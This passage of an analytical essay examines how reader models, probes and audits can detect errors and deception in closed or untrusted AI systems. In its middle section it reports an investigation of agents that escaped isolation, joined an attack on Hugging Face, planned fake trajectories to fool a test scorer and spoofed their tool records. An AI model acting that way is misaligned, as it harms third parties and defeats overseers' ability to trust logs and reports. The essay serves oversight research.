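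The best argument for using a reader model is that it makes different mistakes from text-only detectors. Averaging the Grounding Probe's score with LettuceDetect's improved the ranking and made the probabilities more reliable. The average gap between predicted probabilities and observed error rates was 0.10 for LettuceDetect, 0.07 for the probe and 0.04 for the two averaged. Using the probe only where LettuceDetect was unsure worked less well. AUROC still rose by 0.02 to 0.03, but F1 fell by 0.03 to 0.04 because no single threshold suited the mixture of scores.

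None of this proves that hidden states were essential, since averaging two text classifiers that make different mistakes would also do better than either one alone. A fair comparison would average LettuceDetect with a second fine-tuned text classifier, which Rathmayr and colleagues did not try.

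## What happens when the reader shares the generator's mistakes?

A reader also needs to make different mistakes from the generator it checks. If both models learned the same wrong date for a bridge, the reader will process a sentence giving that date much as it would a true one.

### A ceiling on detection

Suppose a generator makes 100 errors. The reader has learned the right answer in 40 of these cases. In another 20 it has learned something false, but not the same falsehood as the generator. In the last 40 it holds the generator's own false belief. A reader that flags whatever it disbelieves can catch the first 60 errors but none of the last 40. In general,

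maximum recall = 1 − P(reader wrong | generator wrong) × P(same answer | both wrong)

which here is 1 − 0.6 × 0.67, or 0.6.

A trained probe can do somewhat better because it can also respond to the reader's uncertainty or to an obscure subject, so it might flag a shared error in which the reader has low confidence. Shared mistakes are also less of a limit when the reader has a source document, because the limit then applies only to misreadings that both models would make.

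Tan and colleagues found that a second model repeated 9.6% of the first model's consistent errors, which would put the ceiling on detecting these errors at about 90%. But that figure came from one pair of models writing free-form answers, and studies of many models have found much more overlap.

### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compares models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, which had more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random choice. Suppose a reader also gets half of the generator's errors wrong, and chooses the same wrong option in 60% of those cases.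 It would then agree with the generator on 30% of the generator's errors, so it could catch at most 70% of them by comparing answers.

Random choice is too low a baseline for shared errors, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. This doesn't change the ceiling, since the reader misses a shared error whatever caused it. But switching to another reader may not help if the error comes from a plausible wrong option, because the new reader may choose it too.

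Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a similarity measure called CAPA that allows for accuracy:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

c_obs = average over questions of Σ_o p₁(o) p₂(o)

c_exp = p̄₁ p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) × average of 1/(options − 1)

Here p₁(o) and p₂(o) are the probabilities the two models give to option o, and p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities they give to the correct option. c_obs is how often the models would agree if each picked its answers at random from its own probabilities, and c_exp is how often they would agree if their errors were unrelated. Two models that each put all their probability on one of four options and are right 80% of the time would agree on 65.3% of questions if their errors were unrelated. If they instead agree on 80%, κ is (0.80 − 0.653) / 0.347, or about 0.42.

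Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity was higher in the more accurate groups. c_exp treats all questions as equally hard, so models will score above zero even if they only have in common that the same questions are hard for them. This probably isn't the main reason for the trend, because Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose only slightly on harder questions.

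The more accurate models also had more correlated errors in a study of newer models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better and measured the correlation between their errors. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Five small open-weight models were right 66% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.20.

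### Where shared errors come from

Kim and colleagues found that two models agreed more on their errors if they came from the same company or had the same base architecture. Accuracy also mattered after controlling for these factors. A Llama vision model and the text model it was built on gave the same wrong answer to 97% of the questions both got wrong. For Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, the figure was 99.9%, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two.

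The most likely general cause is shared training text, since most developers use much the same web pages, misconceptions included. Distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, should also pass on errors, and two models with the same teacher could inherit the same ones. Developers who tune their models for the same benchmarks may push them towards the same shortcuts. These explanations are plausible, but the studies don't separate their effects. Goel and colleagues found the trend stronger in instruction-tuned models, which suggests that later training contributes. But when Hossain and colleagues applied one form of later training, GRPO, to three small models, the error correlation fell slightly, by 0.02. Their training run lasted only 100 steps, so the result is weak evidence about the much longer training of frontier models.

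Some shared errors may come from a wrong answer key, which counts every model that gives the right answer as mistaken. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports an audit of numerical estimation questions that flagged 5.5% of the answers in the key as possibly wrong. Removing those questions hardly changed the errors that 15 small models had in common. The problem could be much larger for stronger models. If a model scores 92% and gives the true answer to every mislabelled question, a key that is wrong on 4% of questions accounts for half of its apparent errors. Faulty benchmarks could therefore account for part of the rise in similarity between models as they become more capable.

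### Do judges favour familiar text?

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test, Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. Across judges, models more similar to the judge received higher scores, with a partial correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 after controlling for accuracy.

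A judge can produce this result without preferring familiar text. It will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself, and similar models give more such answers. Kim and colleagues found the same effect when they used one model's answers as the answer key for grading others. Each judge overrated most models weaker than itself, especially related ones. It underrated stronger models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were wrong.

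Other researchers have argued that judges favour their own writing because it is their own. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reran four earlier studies with a better control. They took questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than a rival's, and measured the probability that the judge voted for its own. Then they replaced that answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the rival. On the MMLU exam, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers with an average probability of 62%, 19 points higher than for other models' wrong answers. For Llama-3.1-8B the difference was only 0.3 points. Across all the experiments, the control removed about 90% of the measured self-preference, and half of the results lost statistical significance.

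Self-preference is real in some models but much smaller than the early studies suggested. This is only mildly reassuring for someone choosing a reader. Qwen still gave other models' wrong answers a probability of about 43%, and a judge that can't tell right from wrong is a poor check whoever wrote the answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) similarly found harmful self-preference mainly where the judge did badly on the task.

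Judges may favor familiar text even when they didn't write it. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that perplexity influenced judges more than it influenced people, whether or not the judge had written the text. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four model families and never let a judge see its own answers. Each family's answers still got 3 to 8 percentage points more support from a judge of the same family than from the other judges. Those answers were also more predictable to that judge, and controlling for predictability shrank the family effect by 61%.

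Familiarity seems to explain some of the bias but not all of it. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which compared answers in different languages, the correlation between perplexity and preference was only about −0.3 to −0.4. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found self-preference on coding tasks even among the outputs with the lowest perplexity.

These experiments tested the models' stated verdicts. Cross-model perplexity has the bias built in. A trained probe might avoid it, because training on labeled data penalizes a preference for fluent errors, but only if the data contains enough of these errors.

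### Choosing between knowledge and difference

A reader that has learned more catches more errors, but it also tends to be more like a strong generator. Hossain and colleagues' averages allow a rough calculation of how these effects balance. Treat one frontier model's verdicts as the answers to check, and flag each one that a second model disagrees with. If the two models' error rates are e₁ and e₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, then

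P(both wrong) = e₁e₂ + ρ √(e₁(1 − e₁) e₂(1 − e₂))

The six frontier models they tested were wrong 11% of the time on average. The correlation was 0.42 between frontier models from different companies, and only 0.07 between a frontier model and a small open-weight one. For 1,000 verdicts, of which 110 are wrong, this gives:

| Second model | Errors caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier model from another company | 57 | 57 |
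| Small open-weight model | 62 | 292 |
| Coin flip | 55 | 445 |

The small model catches slightly more errors but raises five times as many false alarms. Much of its apparent independence is noise, and the coin flip is even more independent. With only two possible verdicts, two models that are both wrong always agree. On open-ended questions they could give different wrong answers, so the frontier model would probably catch more errors there. Even with two verdicts, the frontier model is clearly the better choice if someone has to review every flag.

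The ideal reader would be both knowledgeable and different. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, had models check one another's solutions on nine tasks and measured

gain = precision − solver accuracy

The gain from a verifier is its precision, the share of accepted solutions that are correct, minus the solver's accuracy. If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the solutions a verifier accepts are right, the gain is 0.15. Gains were larger when the verifier came from another family, and verifiers accepted more wrong solutions from models whose solutions resembled their own. Strong models checked other families well but were poor at checking themselves. Gains were smaller on tasks that depend on factual recall, where checking an answer takes about the same knowledge as producing it.

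Part of this pattern may come from the measure. The gain can't exceed 1 minus the solver's accuracy, so it must be small when the solver is strong, and strong models also tend to write similar solutions. The experiments on token probabilities and on answers without a source found little benefit from changing the reader's family and a large benefit from using a more knowledgeable reader. It seems sensible to choose a reader first for its knowledge, and then to prefer a different family among readers of similar ability.

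Whether two models come from the same company is a crude guide to how different they are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared models by how well a file compressor could shrink their responses together, after allowing for how often each character occurred. This method needs only text, so it works on closed models. Among pairs of 38 models, those whose writing had the least structure in common shared fewer wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks. Their shared-error score averaged 0.086, compared with 0.167 for the most similar pairs, where 0 is chance. The relationship was modest after controlling for accuracy and similarity of meaning (a rank correlation of −0.22), so the method could help narrow down a list of readers but not predict how well one will do.

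### Disagreement among several models

Using several models is another way to get some independence. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, did this with written answers alone. They sampled answers from the generator and from a group of other models, and measured how similar the answers were in meaning:

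AU = 1 − average similarity among the generator's own answers

TU = 1 − average similarity between the generator's answers and the group's

EU = TU − AU

AU is the generator's inconsistency, EU is the extra disagreement with other models, and TU is their total. Suppose a generator says "Chicago" every time it is asked where Obama was born, so AU is 0. If the other models say "Honolulu" and the two answers have a similarity of 0.4, TU and EU are both 0.6, and the error is easy to detect. If the others also say "Chicago", all three values are 0 despite the error.

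Hamidieh and colleagues tested five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, drawing ten answers per question for each method. On average, total uncertainty (TU) had a higher AUROC than aleatoric uncertainty (AU) on every task, with gains of 0.13 to 0.15 on translation, multi-step questions and questions about a conversation. On GPT-4o's answers to short factual questions, the AUROC was 0.70 with TU and 0.59 with AU. Epistemic uncertainty (EU) was most useful where AU was lowest, which is where a generator's confident errors are.

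The method works best when correct answers are similar and wrong ones vary. It did poorly on summaries because two good summaries can differ widely. Gains were also small on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Hamidieh and colleagues attribute this to the variety of acceptable answers, but misconceptions that all the models had learned would also keep gains small. The researchers acknowledge that disagreement understates the risk when models share training data.

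Adding more models helps less and less. Hossain and colleagues express the value of n judges as an equivalent number of independent ones:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ at 0.56, three judges count as 1.4 independent ones, and adding more judges can't raise that above 1/0.56, or about 1.8. The formula measures the statistical evidence in the judges' votes, not the accuracy of their majority. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine counted as about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, which would almost never happen with independent judges.

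Pairwise correlations can understate how often models all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, all failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, about two and a half times as many as their pairwise correlations implied. Voting can't recover a right answer that none of the models gave. Disagreement could still expose such a failure if the models gave different wrong answers, but they often give the same one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

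## What follows for the oversight of closed or untrusted systems?

Regulators, business customers and journalists often have to check models whose internals they cannot inspect. How much a reader model can help them depends on whether the system is only closed or also untrusted. A system that is only closed makes mistakes, but nothing has shaped those mistakes to get past a check. An untrusted system may produce text that training or intent has shaped to look sound.

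Whether a system is closed is separate from whether it is trusted. A hospital that buys summaries of patient notes from a commercial chatbot uses a closed system but has little reason to expect anything worse than ordinary errors. The open models that Cooney and colleagues trained to hide a behaviour are untrusted, even though anyone can probe them. A company's newest agent may be closed to the public but open to its developer, and both may distrust it.

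An overseer of a closed system can expect roughly the performance that experiments report. The hospital could have clinicians label a few thousand summaries, train a probe on a reader, and use it on next month's summaries, as long as neither the chatbot nor the kind of notes changes. Past performance is a poor guide for an untrusted system, because the labelled examples include only the deception that somebody noticed. A reader can still compare the text with evidence that the generator did not write, such as a source document or a server log. But the generator or its developer can optimise text against a known reader, for instance by using the reader's scores as a training target.

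### What an auditor loses with text alone

Goyal, Cen and Ho published the closest measure of this loss in November 2026. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, they varied how much of a model an auditor could inspect, how many labelled examples the auditor had, and how large a probe the auditor trained.

One of their tasks was to detect lies by four open models. Each model had to say whether a simple statement was true, such as "Bishkek is a name of a city", and in many cases a system prompt told it to deceive the user. The probe was a small neural network. At first it received only the user's question and the reply. The researchers then added eight numbers that mostly summarize the probabilities behind the reply's words, followed by hidden states from six depths, starting with the layer nearest the output. These are the AUROCs with 3,000 labelled transcripts and the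 largest probe:

| What the probe received | Mistral 24B | Gemma 27B | Llama 70B | Qwen 72B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.798 | 0.925 | 0.877 | 0.855 | 0.863 |
| Text and probabilities | 0.883 | 0.932 | 0.915 | 0.884 | 0.904 |
| The same, plus one hidden layer | 0.961 | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.996 | 0.981 |
| The same, plus all six hidden layers | 0.989 | 0.994 | 0.989 | 0.998 | 0.993 |

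The layer nearest the output raised the average by 0.08, and the other five together added only 0.01. With that layer, 100 labeled transcripts gave a higher average (0.92) than 3,000 did without it (0.90). For Mistral, though, more labels did make up for the missing layers. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 at any level of access.

The gap of 0.12 between text and one hidden layer probably overstates what an overseer with a good reader would lose on this task by seeing only the text. The text probe received only word counts compressed to 128 numbers, plus the length. Every lie in this dataset is a wrong answer, so a reader that has learned what Bishkek is could catch the lie by checking the fact, which a probe on word counts can hardly do. Goyal and colleagues did not test a reader, and they describe their scores as lower bounds because other methods might do better with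 the same resources.

Some of the gain from using hidden states may come from detecting whether the system prompt ordered the model to deceive. The models had processed that prompt when they produced the hidden states, but the text given to the probe left it out. An auditor could get the same information without access to the model by asking for the prompt.

### When more access did not help

Goyal and colleagues then ran the same probes, without retraining, on the kinds of lie from Liars' Bench described earlier. With all six hidden layers and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar kind of lie to 0.67 on the new ones. Access still helped overall. Across the eight combinations of model and kind of lie for which the paper gives both figures, the average was 0.54 with text alone, which is close to chance, and 0.68 with full access, which is still weak.

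Hidden layers made the probe worse for one kind of lie. In this kind, a user who claims to be planning an attack asks a multiple-choice question about a dangerous subject, and the model lies by choosing a different letter from the one it gives under neutral conditions.

| Model | Text only | Text and probabilities | Plus all six hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.411 | 0.570 | 0.492 |
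| Mistral 24B | 0.455 | 0.558 | 0.471 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.530 | 0.762 | 0.743 |

The drop for Qwen is within the margin of error, but the drops for the other two are larger. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the eight probability numbers carry over because they describe only how the model's predictions were distributed. A hidden state also contains many details specific to the lies in the training data, such as traces of a system prompt that tells the model to deceive. The multiple-choice setting has no such prompt, so a probe that relies on those traces will fail there.

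When the researchers went from 100 to 3,000 labelled transcripts, performance on new kinds of lie fell by an average of 0.015 to 0.028 for probes with hidden layers and rose a little for probes without them. Performance improved in four of the eleven combinations.

The most informative test for closed systems involved models that deny knowing something dangerous. With full access, the probe scored 0.87 on Qwen's answers. But every admission of knowledge was honest, so the probe could score well just by separating "yes" from "no". Among denials alone, the score fell to 0.62, although this figure depends on only 47 honest denials. On the same test, probes scored 0.62 on Llama and 0.69 on Mistral. Text alone is almost no help in judging such denials, and these probes did not do much better even with full access.

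Broader training might change that, as it seems to have for Hollinsworth and colleagues' self-probes. An overseer who can only use a reader would then lose much more on such lies than these averages suggest.

### Missing prompts, reasoning and tool records

Outsiders usually lack more than the weights. They may not have the system prompt, the reasoning a model writes before its answer, or the record of what an agent did with its tools. Any of these could reveal a contradiction that isn't visible in the final answer.

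METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows what outsiders can do with such records. In July 2026, OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills in which some tasks turned out to be impossible. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how to fool the program that scored the test.

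Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The researchers could not query the main model involved or search OpenAI's systems themselves, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

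The reasoning was valuable because the agents wrote openly about their plans. One considered leaving a "sanitized fake trajectory" for the scorer to find. But OpenAI allowed only thirty raw excerpts in the published report, so the public can examine far less of the reasoning than the investigators could.

The choice of transcripts also mattered, because even an accurate reader can't flag a transcript that the overseer never receives. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit it added a set of 1,196 from a broader search, and the investigators substantially revised their account.

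Tool records were also not fully reliable. At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contained faked tool calls. The agents had found a way to replace part of the system that ran their commands, so the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST".

The fakes that METR found were small, obvious experiments, and the steps to set them up were visible in the transcripts. The agents' written reasons were always about tricking the automated scorer, not people. Still, checking an agent's report against its tool record works only if the record is genuine, because a reader can't detect a contradiction if both contain the same falsehood. Overseers of untrusted agents therefore need logs from a system that the agents cannot alter.

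The investigation also used models to sort text for people on a large scale. Most transcripts were far too long to read, often millions of tokens, so the investigators had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol search them and pick out passages for a person to check. These search agents missed some of the faked tool calls, including those by the agent that had set up the main message board. One search agent described a malicious code submission without making clear that its innocent-looking label was deceptive.

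About 5% of the attacking agents were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the investigators were partly using a model to check itself, which makes shared errors more likely. METR could not rule out that its analysis agents had lied. It also concluded that people could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI help.

These were prompted judgments, and a probe on an unrelated open model might have made different mistakes. Nobody seems to have tried such a probe on transcripts this long. AgentDecept's method of taking the highest token score would probably need changing, because a longer transcript gives more chances for a false alarm.

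### What audit rules provide

Few auditors have a legal right to even this much. From 2028, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* will require companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. Auditors will get "all materials reasonably necessary", but the developer may restrict copying and note-taking and require them to work on its premises. They will check whether the developer has met the Act's requirements, such as publishing and following a plan for catastrophic risks, which they could do without testing whether a model lies.

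Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Companies that signed a nonbinding accord with the White House have until the end of December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports.

The European Union has given its regulator, the European Commission, much stronger powers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand a model's weights and source code, as well as permission to "inspect and modify the system state" while using the model. That wording seems to cover hidden states. The Commission can ask for the same access as the developer's employees, and can make the developer turn off logs that would record what the Commission examined. It can also appoint independent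 experts to carry out the evaluation.

The Commission could therefore train self-probes on a commercial model without having to rely on a separate reader. But only the Commission and the experts it appoints have these powers. The regulation gives hospitals, journalists and independent researchers no access, so a reader may still be their best tool.

### The dispute over wider access

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that companies should not assess their own work. They point out that the public learned of the OpenAI and Anthropic hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. There is also a technical argument for access to a model's internals, since some deception leaves no trace in the text. Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only send it queries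 did not. The training data may have helped as much as the weights, so the exercise does not show how much the activations alone would help.

Developers reasonably object that access could expose trade secrets and private data. As Goyal and colleagues note, outsiders have used ordinary query access to infer properties of a model's design, extract its training text, train imitations and get around its safety rules. Transcripts may also contain users' private conversations.

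Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI also sought significant control over what auditors may publish, again to protect trade secrets. A month earlier, after the heads of both companies had said they would welcome outside evaluators, a letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for the arrangement, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Inspection on the developer's premises, as Illinois allows, removes much of the risk of copying but doesn't settle who decides what the public learns.

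As a compromise, the developer could keep the weights and hand over hidden states for transcripts the auditor chooses. The lie-detection results suggest that one layer near the output might be enough. But an auditor who distrusts the developer would also need to know that the hidden states are genuine.

Another experiment by Goyal and colleagues suggests that this is difficult. They simulated a developer who sometimes reported a small classifier's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. When the probe received only the classifier's yes-or-no output, its AUROC stayed at 0.50, however much data it had. Adding the raw score and then all three hidden layers raised the average to about 0.69. Much of the gain came from the layer nearest the input, probably because that layer keeps more information about what the classifier received.

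These were tiny classifiers with five inputs, so the numbers may not apply to language models. Still, the best layer for detecting a lying model may be a poor choice for detecting a dishonest developer. An auditor could avoid this problem by running the model directly, but that would require wider access, which developers resist giving.

### What to do with a flag

An overseer who has only text and a reader must decide what to do with the scores. Suppose a chatbot makes 10,000 factual claims, of which 5% are false. A detector with 70% recall and a 10% false positive rate, about as good as Obeso and colleagues' best probes, flags 350 of the 500 false claims and 950 of the 9,500 true ones. Only 350 of the 1,300 flags are right, or 27%. In general,

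share of flags that are right = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of claims that are false, r is recall and f is the false positive rate. If only 1% of the claims were false, the same detector would raise 1,060 flags, of which 70 would be right.

A detector like this is too inaccurate to block answers automatically or to support an accusation against a developer. But it could work well for deciding what people should check first. Reviewers who check the 1,300 flagged claims will find up to 350 errors, whereas 1,300 claims picked at random would contain about 65.

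The reviewers should also check a random sample of the claims that the detector did not flag. Of these 8,700 claims, 150 are false, so a sample of 300 would contain about five errors. If the detector's recall fell by half, perhaps because the developer had updated the chatbot, the sample would contain about 11. This warning is noisy, but it would also work for an untrusted system whose text had changed to avoid the detector, if the reviewers can recognise the errors themselves.

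Combining a probe's score with a text classifier's, as Rathmayr and colleagues did, can improve the ranking of outputs before anyone sets a threshold. Whenever the generator changes, the overseer would have to use new labelled examples to choose the threshold and the weight of each score again.

Escalation means sending flagged claims to a slower and more accurate check, such as a web search or a stronger model. Suppose the second check catches 90% of the false claims it receives and wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones. It would keep 315 false claims and about 48 true ones out of the 1,300 flagged, so 87% of the remaining flags would be right. Overall recall would fall from 70% to 63%. This calculation assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both tend to reject true claims about obscure subjects, more false alarms will remain.

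Overseers looking for deception by agents may have to miss more deceptive runs to keep false alarms manageable, since AgentDecept's combined detector caught only 36% of them at a 2% false positive rate. They could then treat a flag as a reason to ask the developer for more evidence. For example, an auditor might run a reader over the final reports and tool records of thousands of runs, then request the full reasoning and independent server logs for the few dozen with the highest scores. A developer may agree to that more readily than to releasing everything. The auditor could also include some randomly chosen runs in the request to check for deception the reader missed.
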